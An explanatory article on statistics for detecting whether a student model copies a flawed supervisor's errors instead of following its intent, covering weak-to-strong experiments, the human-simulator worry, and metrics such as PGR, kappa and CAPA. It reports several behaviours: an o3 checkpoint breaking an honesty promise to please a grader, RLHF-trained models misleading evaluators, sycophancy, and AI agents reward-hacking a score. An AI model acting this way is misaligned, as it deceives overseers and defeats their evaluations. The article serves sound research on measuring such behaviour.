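# Statistical power for telling supervisor-imitating students from intent-following students

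## The two kinds of student and the experiment that separates them

Developers train language models partly on judgments. A person or a second model marks an answer as right or wrong, or picks the better of two, and training adjusts the model's outputs to fit those judgments. Every judge makes mistakes. A model trained this way may have learned what the judge was trying to assess, or it may have learned to predict the judgments themselves, including the mistakes. Telling the two apart takes an experiment with enough statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists.

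Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers to science questions as right or wrong, and 900 of the marks are correct. The other 100 answers are wrong but written confidently and in detail, and the grader marks them right. Two models train on marks like these and then judge 1,000 new answers with the same mix.

| Answers in the fresh batch | Grader's verdict | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
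| 900 that the grader judges correctly | correct | correct | correct |
| 100 confident wrong answers | "right" | "right" | "wrong" |

A developer who had only the grader's marks would score the first student at 100% and the second at 90%, and would keep the first. Scored against a key of correct answers, the first would get 90% and the second 100%. Both students score the same on the 900 ordinary answers, so testing on those cannot separate them, however much of it is done.

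The grader here is the *supervisor*, the person or weaker model whose judgments serve as training labels. The *student* is the model that learns from those labels, and it is usually more capable than the supervisor. The *intent* is what the supervisor was trying to judge, in this case whether the answer is correct. A *supervisor-imitating student* predicts the supervisor's verdict, including its errors, while an *intent-following student* gives the answer the supervisor was aiming at, even where the supervisor errs. The 100 confident wrong answers are *divergence items*, test items on which the supervisor's judgment differs from the intended answer. Most real students copy some of the supervisor's errors and correct others, so an experiment has to measure how often a student copies them.

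Graders like this are fairly common. Annotators in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) trusted assertive answers more and caught fewer of the factual errors in them. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gave credit for depth and the number of references even when the answer's credibility was doubtful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), it raised human approval by 14.3% on programming tasks but barely raised correctness, and evaluators approved more of the wrong outputs than before.

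All of these errors are dangerous as training labels because they follow a pattern. A student cannot predict a slip of attention, but it can learn that confident, detailed answers get good marks, a short rule that fits many labels.

### The worry that a model simulates its judge

The best-known statement of this worry is a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, answers questions about the situation, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train the reporter on simple scenes in which they can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about scenes too complicated for them to follow.

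Two different reporters would pass this training. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows one, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have forecast the image. The direct translator therefore answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there, because a person watching the video would think so.

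The two reporters give identical answers on the training scenes, so the labels can't be used to choose between them. A single labelling mistake favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and so fits the data better. The human simulator corresponds to the supervisor-imitating student, and the other reporter to the intent-following student.

The argument concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues looked for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, and they left open which reporter a real network would become. There are reasons to expect something better than pure simulation. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks fit simple functions first. If a student already has a good concept of correctness, that concept may be simpler for it to fit than the supervisor's mixture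 of truth and error, and the student may smooth the errors away. The research group EleutherAI makes the same argument in Bayesian terms: the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth.

Neither account gives much reason to expect that a student will avoid copying the error of a grader who is swayed by confident answers. Harris and colleagues make an exception for errors that are both systematic and simple, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user). Training tends to pick up such a rule because it is simple and explains many labels.

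The most direct recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, start from the same difficulty, that a model seeking the grader's approval and a model following the developers' intent act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To create a conflict, they further trained copies of a model on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what the developers want. One task made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing the job. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time after training on documents in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier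 checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. These results show that a large model can change its behaviour to suit what it believes the grader rewards, and that this tendency can grow during training. They don't estimate how often a model would copy the errors in a set of labels, which is a different behaviour.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Testing for imitation requires a supervisor that makes errors, a student capable of doing better, and a way to know where the errors are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a practical way to get all three. The paper addresses a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models were not available to study, so the experiments used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a more capable model as the student.

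1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. This is the supervisor, and its errors come from its limited ability.
2. The supervisor then labelled a set of examples that it had not trained on. Some of these labels were wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model on the supervisor's labels alone. This is the student.
4. They fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct labels. Burns and colleagues call its performance the strong ceiling. In what follows this copy is the *reference student*.

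The experimenters then scored all three models against correct labels on test items. Because they have these labels, they can compare them with the supervisor's verdicts and find every divergence item in the test set. Developers who rely on human judgment alone cannot do this.

The tasks were 22 standard language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On the language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the supervisor and the reference student. On the ChatGPT preference task, the share recovered was typically closer to a tenth.

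The students also imitated. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if they repeated some of the errors. More surprisingly, larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues rightly warn against extrapolating that trend to human supervisors. Training on vast amounts of human writing gives a model many examples of the errors people make, but no particular exposure to the errors of a small model. Imitating a human judge may therefore be much easier.

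The method comes from the 2023 experiment, but that experiment's numbers are old. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, kept the design and changed nearly everything else. Their supervisor and student were two small open models from the Qwen family. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents, working in parallel for five days, recovered 97%. The best of the agents' methods also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

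Theoretical work has also shifted towards which of a supervisor's errors a student learns. In the mathematical model of *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student learns only the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent, so two equally accurate supervisors can leave their students with very different mistakes. The literature review in *Trust Functions* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account, in which students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data makes correction possible. On either view, a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how much error a student will copy, so researchers have to test the student itself.

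### Correct labels as a stand-in for intent

Experiments use correct labels in place of the supervisor's intent, because intent isn't in any answer key. For chess puzzles, this substitution loses almost nothing, since the supervisor was trying to name the best move and the key contains it. In other tasks, correct labels leave out part of what the supervisor intended.

A correct answer may not be what the supervisor intended. A supervisor who wants explanations that a ten-year-old can follow may prefer a simplified answer to an exact one, so a student that gives the exact answer matches the answer key without doing what the supervisor wanted. The ChatGPT preference task is harder to interpret because its "correct" labels were themselves human choices between responses, made by the kind of judge who may be persuaded by a confident tone. A student that reproduced those labels perfectly would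 get the highest possible score, but it could still be a perfect simulator of human raters. On this task, the experiment can test whether the student copies the small model but not whether it copies people.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. When the key is wrong and the supervisor is right, the item looks like a divergence item, and a student that answers correctly appears to be imitating the supervisor. A handful of these items does little harm among a few hundred divergence items, but it might if there are only 20.

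However accurate the answer key, a test covers only the supervisor errors it contains. If it contains many arithmetic slips but no cases where confident prose misled the supervisor, a student could correct every slip and still share the supervisor's weakness for confident prose. EleutherAI repeated the experiment on open models and found that students beat their supervisors across 21 datasets. It concluded that even when a model generalizes in the desired direction, confirming this takes a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

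### A test with 20 divergence items

The grader from the opening example errs on one answer in ten, so a test set of 200 answers contains about 20 divergence items. If the student gives the grader's wrong verdict on 7 of them, that count alone does not establish copying. There are only two possible verdicts, so any mistake the student makes on a divergence item matches the grader's, whatever its cause, and the student would have misjudged some confident wrong answers even without the grader's influence.

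An arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues shows how a false-positive rate can mislead without a baseline. They trained a model with a reward that partly rewarded agreement with users' wrong sums. The model's false-positive rate, the share of wrong sums it called right, was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. Without the first figure, the second could be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

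For comparison, suppose the reference student gives the wrong verdict on 4 of the same 20 items. The rates are then 35% and 20%, a difference of 15 percentage points. This gap could come from copying or from which 20 items happened to be sampled.

To decide, statisticians treat the items as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same for tests of language models in general. The *null hypothesis* is the claim under test, here that the two students have the same underlying rate, so that training on the grader's labels added no copying. A *false positive* is a test result that indicates a difference when none exists, and a *false negative* is a failure to detect a real difference. The *significance level* is the false-positive rate that researchers accept before seeing the data, conventionally 5%.

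The *standard error* measures how far an estimate would typically move from one draw of items to the next. For a proportion p on n items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 items, it is 10.7 percentage points for the student and 8.9 for the reference student. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 13.9 points.

A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −12 to +42 points. If researchers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval contains zero, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It also contains 40 points, a difference that would mean the student had adopted half of the errors that the reference student avoids. The calculation is rough with so few items, and it treats the two sets of verdicts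 as independent although both students judged the same answers. Comparing the verdicts item by item usually narrows the interval somewhat.

Researchers can also calculate beforehand how often such an experiment would detect copying if it were real. If the true rates were 35% and 20%, a test on 20 divergence items would reach significance only about one time in five. This probability is the experiment's *power* against a 15-point difference, and the other four times in five would be false negatives. Even if the student's true rate were 50%, the power would be only a little over one half.

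### "No imitation" as the null hypothesis

In most research the null hypothesis is the disappointing outcome. EleutherAI, for instance, changed the training objective to encourage the student to be confident in its own predictions, and this did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. Two significance tests gave P values of 0.135 and 0.079. (A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions were all true.) Neither was below 0.05, so the team described its evidence as weak. The experiment was too limited to support a stronger claim, which the researchers would presumably have liked to make.

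In a test for imitation, the incentives are reversed. The null hypothesis is that the student copies no more than the reference student does, which is the result a developer hopes for. Having too few divergence items or too much noise in the answers makes a significant difference less likely, and so makes the hoped-for result more likely. A developer who wanted only reassurance would therefore do best to run a small experiment.

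A nonsignificant result does not prove the null hypothesis. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list treating it as proof among the errors they catalogue, and point out that noise in a small study can hide even a large effect. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* covered 55 studies and found that misreadings of significance tests are widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training. If a paper's abstract reports "no significant imitation", many readers will probably take it to mean "no imitation".

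A test set can be too small to detect imitation in any student. Suppose it contains three divergence items, and the student copies the supervisor's error on all three while the reference student copies none. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for very small counts, gives a P value of 0.10. This is the most extreme result possible with three items, so no student could produce a significant one.

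## Measuring how far a student copies its supervisor's errors

The test with 20 divergence items counted how often each student gave the grader's wrong verdict. Most published experiments report a different measure, usually accuracy or a number calculated from it. Copying changes these measures, but so do other factors, so the choice of measure affects what an experiment can find.

A hypothetical test makes the measures easier to compare. Three students answer 1,000 two-choice items, of which the supervisor gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The reference student learned from correct labels, and the other two learned from the supervisor's labels. The *copying student* gives the supervisor's answer on a random fifth of all items, whatever it would have answered by itself. The *careless student* picked up none of the supervisor's errors, but its training went badly, and it makes extra mistakes on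 items that the supervisor gets right.

| | Reference student | Copying student | Careless student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 700 items the supervisor gets right | 665 | 672 | 630 |
| Right answers on the 300 divergence items | 210 | 168 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Agreement with the supervisor | 75.5% | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| Error-copying rate | 30% | 44% | 30% |

### Accuracy and overall agreement

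The copying student and the careless student are both right 84% of the time, so accuracy cannot separate them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) made the same point about image classifiers and people in *Beyond accuracy*. Two systems can be right equally often while solving the task in quite different ways, so comparing them requires checking which items each one gets wrong. Here the copying student loses 42 right answers on the divergence items. It gains 7 on other items because copying the supervisor's right answers corrects some of its own mistakes. The careless student loses right answers only on ordinary items.

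Overall agreement is the share of items on which student and supervisor give the same answer. It puts the three students in a sensible order, but most of it comes from items on which the supervisor is right. Write W for the supervisor's accuracy, a for the student's accuracy on the items that the supervisor gets right, and r for the student's error-copying rate. In a two-choice task,

agreement = Wa + (1 − W)r

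accuracy = Wa + (1 − W)(1 − r)

If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, raising a, the student's agreement with the supervisor on items the supervisor gets right, by 5 percentage points adds 4.5 points to overall agreement, as much as raising r, its agreement on items the supervisor gets wrong, by 45 points. A student that only got slightly better at the items the supervisor gets right could therefore look like a heavy imitator if judged by overall agreement.

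Subtracting the accuracy formula from the agreement formula cancels the ordinary items and leaves (1 − W)(2r − 1), which is positive only when r is above one half. So if a paper reports both agreement and accuracy for a two-choice task, a reader can tell whether the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors, even if the paper doesn't report divergence items separately.

### A model of copying

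The error-copying rate uses only the divergence items, and it separates the copying student (44%) from the careless one (30%). But 44% overstates the share of errors that the student copied, because the reference student makes 30% of the same errors without being taught to.

A simple model connects the two rates. On each divergence item, the student copies the supervisor's answer with probability c. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, it answers by itself, and then it makes the same error with probability e. Its error-copying rate is

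r = c + (1 − c)e

The reference student never copies, so its rate is e. The imitation gap is the difference between the two:

c + (1 − c)e − e = c(1 − e)

With a copying probability of c = 0.2 and an error rate without copying of e = 0.3, the student's rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 and the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The gap is smaller than c because the student would have made 30% of the copied errors anyway. Dividing the gap by 1 − e gives the copying probability, 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.2.

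The correction matters most on hard items. If the reference student already makes 80% of the supervisor's errors, a student that copies half the time exceeds that rate by only 10 points. A test filled with items everyone gets wrong would therefore have many divergence items but almost no way to detect copying.

Knowing a supervisor's accuracy tells us little about what sets c. *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives a toy case in which supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on the supervisor. The model takes c as given, and it makes two assumptions that real students may violate.

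Estimating the copying rate c from the gap assumes that copying is unrelated to item difficulty. A student might well copy the supervisor mainly on items where it has no good answer of its own, and it would often have got those wrong anyway. The gap then understates how much the student copies, although it still correctly measures how many extra errors the copying causes. A single value of c can also hide differences between kinds of error. If a student copies every error caused by confident prose but no arithmetic slips, its average c describes neither kind, so it makes sense to report the gap separately for each kind when the experimenter can tell them apart.

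The model also assumes that training on the supervisor's labels has no effect other than copying. Faulty labels may make a student worse in general, which would raise its error rate on divergence items without any imitation. One check is to compare students on ordinary items, where copying can only help. A student that does worse there than the reference student has some other problem. Another check is to train a separate student on labels with the same number of errors in random places. Burns and colleagues built labels like these in a side experiment. No student can predict a random error, so any accuracy this student loses relative to the reference student is due to noise. Only errors that the supervisor-trained student makes beyond that loss suggest copying.

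### Two answers or more

In a two-choice task, every mistake on a divergence item matches the supervisor's. Adding answer choices makes copying easier to detect, because an independent mistake can then differ from the supervisor's. Suppose a student working by itself is wrong on 30% of divergence items and its wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Then e is 0.3 with two options but 0.1 with four, since only a third of the mistakes match the supervisor's. With four options, a student with c = 0.2 has an error-copying rate of 28%, compared with 10% for the reference student. The gap grows from 14 to 18 points, but the lower baseline helps more because it makes the gap easier to detect.

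Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the options, though. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and models that learned from similar text tend to choose the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Adding options lowers e but not to zero, and even an experiment with ten options needs a reference student to measure e.

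In their 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues converted all 22 language benchmarks to two-choice questions. Their chess task instead required the model to produce a move. A typical position allows dozens of moves, so a student that played the supervisor's exact wrong move was better evidence of copying than one that shared its wrong answer on a two-choice question.

### Agreement in the 2023 experiments

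Burns and colleagues found high agreement between students and supervisors on language tasks, chess and chat preferences, at every model size. Agreement was lower among larger students, and it fell most on items the supervisor got wrong. The team also saw this decline when it scored predicted probabilities instead of answers.

They also tried a *confidence loss*, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the labels. Agreement fell considerably, mainly because students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which by the subtraction above means that those students repeated fewer than half of the supervisor's errors on two-choice tasks.

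These results are good evidence that students share errors with their supervisors and that the training method affects how many. They are weaker evidence of copying, because the published curves compare ordinary training with the confidence loss and leave out the reference student's rate on the same items. A student can agree with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right without copying anything. In the invented test, for example, the reference student agrees with the supervisor on 75.5% of items, while the supervisor is right on 70%.

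The same omission affects the finding about size. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, so e falls as the student grows, and the error-copying rate falls with it. Suppose c stays at 0.2 while e drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The error-copying rate drops from 60% to 36%, which looks like a strong trend away from imitation, although the student copies as often as before. The imitation gap rises from 10 points to 16. Larger students may really have copied less in 2023, and Burns and colleagues point to earlier work in which models had trouble fitting other models' predictions, but the error-copying rate alone can't show whether they did.

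### Scores in place of verdicts

A student often produces a probability, and converting it to a verdict loses information. If a grader model's confidence that a wrong answer is right falls from 95% to 55%, its verdict is still "right". One way to use the probabilities is to compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

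Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, calculated it only on divergence items. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". Each of the 12 datasets had its own rule for Bob's errors. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They tested whether a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, would find the correct answer while the model was giving Bob's.

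On two-choice items where Alice and Bob disagree, Bob's label is always the opposite of the truth. An AUROC of 1 therefore means that the probe ranks these items entirely by the truth, and 0 means entirely by Bob's labels. Probes trained only on Alice's prompts still mostly tracked the truth on Bob's, especially in the model's middle layers, but in later layers some followed the model's output instead. A student may therefore repeat the supervisor's error in its answers while still representing the correct answer internally, and the error-copying rate measures only the answers.

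AUROC on divergence items has a convenient scale, but it does not depend on the threshold the student uses to approve solutions. For example, a student that scores every correct solution above 0.8 and every wrong one between 0.6 and 0.7 has a perfect AUROC of 1. If it approves anything above 0.5, however, it also approves every wrong solution that its supervisor approved.

It also needs both true and false items among the disagreements, and systematic errors often supply only one kind. Mallen and colleagues had to leave out a dataset on book authors for this reason. Bob's rule was to check the author's first name, so he and Alice disagreed only when the first name was right but the author was wrong, and the correct answer was always no. The grader swayed by confident answers has the same problem, because all 100 of its errors are wrong answers marked right, with no right answers marked wrong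 to rank them against. When errors run in one direction, experimenters need to compare the student with the reference student on either the error-copying rate or the average score given to these items.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual headline number in weak-to-strong research is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR). With S for the student's accuracy, W for the supervisor's and R for the reference student's,

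PGR = (S − W) / (R − W)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the reference student has a PGR of 1.

Under the copying model, PGR is the share of items that a student answers by itself. The model assumes that a student copies its supervisor on a share c of all items, as the copying student does. It is as accurate as the supervisor (W) on those items and as accurate as the reference student (R) on the rest. Its overall accuracy is therefore S = cW + (1 − c)R, and the formula reduces to PGR = 1 − c. The copying student has a PGR of (84 − 70) / (87.5 − 70) = 0.8, which is correct because it copies a fifth of the items.

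The careless student also has a PGR of 0.8, even though it copies none of its supervisor's errors. PGR measures how far a student falls short of the reference student for any reason, including too little data, a badly chosen learning rate or noisy labels. We can therefore interpret 1 − PGR as a copying rate only if copying is the sole cause of the shortfall.

A student can also score well while copying its supervisor's errors. Goel and colleagues argue that the reference student is not a ceiling, because a supervisor sometimes has knowledge that the stronger model lacks. In their experiments, which paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks, the reference students were right on 86.3% of test items on average, while at least one of the two, reference student or supervisor, was right on 89.2%. Picking up some of this extra knowledge raises a student's PGR,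 which can hide errors it copied elsewhere. They therefore reported the student's gain in accuracy over its starting point instead of PGR.

Burns and colleagues found a pattern in accuracy over time that suggests copying. On chat preferences, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy against the correct labels rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping each run at its best point raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on the language tasks, though identifying that point requires correct labels. If the decline comes from students learning the supervisor's errors, as the team believed, then c grows during training, and two experiments that stop at different points will measure different amounts of copying.

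PGR was still the standard measure in 2026. The AI agents that recovered 97% of the gap optimized PGR directly, and Anthropic's technical account mentions that they sometimes reward-hacked, meaning they raised the score in ways the researchers had not intended. A score that agents optimize directly needs a separate check on the divergence items.

**When the denominator is small.** PGR is a ratio, and it becomes erratic when the supervisor and the reference student perform almost equally well. Mallen and colleagues used a version of it for their probes, with AUROC in place of accuracy. The floor was a probe that had learned Bob's labels, and the ceiling was one that had learned the correct labels. Some rows of their results look like this:

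| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Lowest PGR of any probing method | Highest PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −8.43 | −0.93 |
| Authors | 0.64 | 0.64 | −23.80 | 5.38 |

On the authors dataset, the floor and the ceiling agree to two decimal places. A chance-level probe (AUROC 0.50) would be 0.14 below the floor. If the ceiling were 0.006 above the floor, that probe's PGR would be about −23. The value of −23.80 therefore reflects an ordinary failure divided by a very small gap between floor and ceiling. The value of 5.38 is no more meaningful, and it doesn't show that a probe recovered five times the available gap.

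A few such values can badly distort an average. The probing method with the −23.80 value has a mean PGR of −2.63 across the 11 datasets in the table. Mallen and colleagues avoided this by averaging the AUROC values first and then taking a single ratio, which gives 0.15 for the same method.

A standard approximation shows how the noise grows. If the three accuracies have independent errors, the standard error of PGR is

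√(SE_S² + PGR² × SE_R² + (1 − PGR)² × SE_W²) / (R − W)

For the copying student, the standard error of PGR on 1,000 items is about 0.08, so a PGR of 0.8 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.64 to 0.96. If the supervisor were only 2 points worse than the reference student, the standard error would be about 0.7, and the result would be consistent with any degree of imitation, from none to complete. The imitation gap can be noisy when there are few divergence items, but it isn't divided by the accuracy difference between the supervisor and the reference student, so a small difference doesn't inflate its error in this way.

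### Error consistency

Researchers who compare image classifiers with people faced a similar problem and settled on *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced. It asks how often two systems are right or wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

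p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

of the items. Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, an old measure of agreement between human raters, applied to correctness. With p_obs for the overlap that actually occurs,

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

It is 0 when errors overlap only by chance and 1 when the two systems are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa can be interpreted as a copying probability. Suppose two systems are equally accurate, and one copies the other with probability c and otherwise answers independently. They overlap on all the copied items and on a share p_exp of the rest, so p_obs = c + (1 − c)p_exp. Substituting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c.

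Dividing the imitation gap, r − e, by 1 − e gives c = (r − e) / (1 − e), which has the form of a kappa. In kappa, the chance level e is calculated from the two systems' accuracies, assuming that independent systems make unrelated errors, whereas in the imitation gap it comes from a reference student's results on the same test.

That assumption makes kappa misleading as a measure of imitation, because some items are hard for everyone. In the invented test, the reference student has a kappa of 0.30 with a supervisor whose labels it never saw. The copying student has 0.46, more than twice its true copying rate of 0.2, and the careless student has 0.23. Real systems also share errors without copying. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 standard image networks trained on the same dataset of labelled photographs and found that their errors were highly consistent with one another, more so than those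 of human observers. None of the networks had copied another's answers. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. To use kappa as evidence of copying, an experimenter has to subtract the reference student's kappa, or at least report it alongside.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when the two accuracies differ, as they do by design in weak-to-strong experiments. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student 95%, and the supervisor also makes every error the student makes. Their errors overlap as much as those accuracies allow, but kappa is only 0.22. Kappa is 0 if exactly one system is perfect and undefined if both are. Klein and colleagues derive a correction factor for the mismatch and show that it vanishes when the system that might be copied is right exactly half the time. This is hard to arrange in a two-choice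 task, because a supervisor with that accuracy would be guessing.

Klein and colleagues also tested kappa's precision by simulating pairs of equally accurate classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 items, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, and it was wider for classifiers close to perfect accuracy. The copying student and the reference student differ by 0.16, which is less than that width. When accuracy is near perfect, small samples also bias the estimate downwards, because one of the classifiers makes no errors in some resamples and kappa drops to 0. The team then reanalysed a benchmark of 52 image models ranked by kappa, and no model's interval was clear of its neighbours'.

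They recommend at least 1,000 items per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. For a test of imitation, the number of divergence items matters more than the total, and lower supervisor accuracy provides more of them. In 1,000 items, a supervisor who is right 75% of the time makes 250 errors, while one who is right 90% of the time makes 100. Their significance test needs more caution because it tests whether kappa differs from 0, and a reference student can easily get a significant result. A significant kappa shows that two systems find the same items hard, which is not enough to show that one imitates the other.

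### Counting which mistake, and how confidently

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer is right. On a question with four options, two models that choose different wrong answers count as consistent, although neither can have copied the other on that item. Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It keeps the form of kappa but changes how both observed agreement and chance agreement are calculated.

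For observed agreement, CAPA takes the probabilities that the two models give to each option, multiplies them option by option, adds up the products and averages over the questions. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For chance agreement, it uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct option and assumes that the remainder spreads evenly over the wrong ones. With K options per question and average probabilities p̄₁ and p̄₂ on the correct one, chance agreement is

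p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1)

CAPA is clearly better than error consistency for tests with several options. In two-choice tasks scored on verdicts alone, without probabilities, it reduces to error consistency, and Goel and colleagues found that adding probabilities made little difference there. CAPA also shares error consistency's weakness on hard items, since it rises when two models choose the same distractor, whether or not one learned from the other.

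CAPA is sensitive to confidence because it uses probabilities. If two identical models give 80% to the correct option on every two-choice question, their observed agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, their chance agreement is also 0.68, and CAPA is 0. If both were instead certain of every answer, and right on the same 80% of questions, CAPA would be 1. A training method that makes students more confident, such as the confidence loss, could therefore change CAPA without changing any of the students' answers.

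Goel and colleagues mainly used CAPA to compare the supervisor with a student that had not yet trained on its labels. Students gained more on tasks where the two were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, and controlling for that gap shrank it to −0.35. A low CAPA at this stage shows that the supervisor and student start with different weaknesses, but it doesn't show how much the student will copy the supervisor's errors.

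Goel and colleagues also measured copying more directly in the same experiments. They grouped the test items by whether the supervisor and the reference student were each right, then scored the student on each group. When only the supervisor was wrong, the student was right on 71.9% of items and repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%. When the supervisor and the reference student were both wrong, the student was right on only about 12% of items.

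The 28.1% is not the copying rate, because it covers only items that one particular reference student got right. Some of those right answers were lucky, and a second reference student would get some of the same items wrong. Retraining a model on a different random part of the data flipped about 11% of its predictions, even when all the labels were correct. Over all divergence items, the luck roughly cancels because other answers flip from wrong to right.

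The published averages allow a rough calculation over all the datasets. The supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of test items, and they and the reference student were both wrong on 10.8% of all items, so e is about 0.52. This means that a stronger model made more than half of the supervisors' errors without any help from them. Combining the two groups gives the student an error-copying rate of about 0.59, so the imitation gap is about 7 points and c is about 0.15. These figures could be off by several points, because the group averages weight every dataset equally regardless of size, and recombining them gives the student an accuracy of 83.9%, while Goel and colleagues report 82.5%. The value of e is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those group averages.

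## How large a difference to expect, and how small a one matters

The averages that Goel and colleagues published imply an imitation gap of about 7 percentage points. Anyone planning a new test has to decide whether to look for a gap of that size, a larger one or a smaller one. That choice depends on two numbers. The *expected gap* is a forecast of how much the student copies, based on evidence about students. The *smallest gap that matters* is the least copying that would change the conclusion, and the planner sets it before the test according to how much harm copied errors would do.

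Confusing the expected gap with the smallest gap that matters can leave a test with too little power. Suppose a developer expects a gap of 20 points but could accept no more than 5. A test with 80% power against a 20-point gap has only about 29% power against a 10-point gap, which is twice what the developer can accept, and about 11% against a 5-point gap, so the developer learns little if the test finds nothing. A test meant to support a claim of no imitation needs high power at the smallest gap that matters, whatever gap the developer expects.

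Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, object to planning a study around the smallest important effect, because that effect may be far larger than any real one and the study will then be too small. Their example is a survey on whether attractive parents have more daughters. Earlier research suggests that any true difference is below 0.3 percentage points, so calculating the survey's power to detect a 5-point difference is pointless, even if no smaller difference would be important. This is a good objection to studies that hope to discover an effect, but it has less force for a test of imitation, where missing a gap too small to matter does no harm. The expected gap is still needed to judge a significant result, because such a result may greatly overstate the true gap.

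### A student built to copy

The reference student's imitation gap is zero by definition, so it marks the bottom of the scale. To mark the top, an experimenter can build a student to predict the supervisor's verdict. In the copying model, this student has a copying probability of 1, so its gap is 1 − e, where e is the rate at which the reference student makes the supervisor's errors. If e is 30%, the top of the scale is 70 percentage points.

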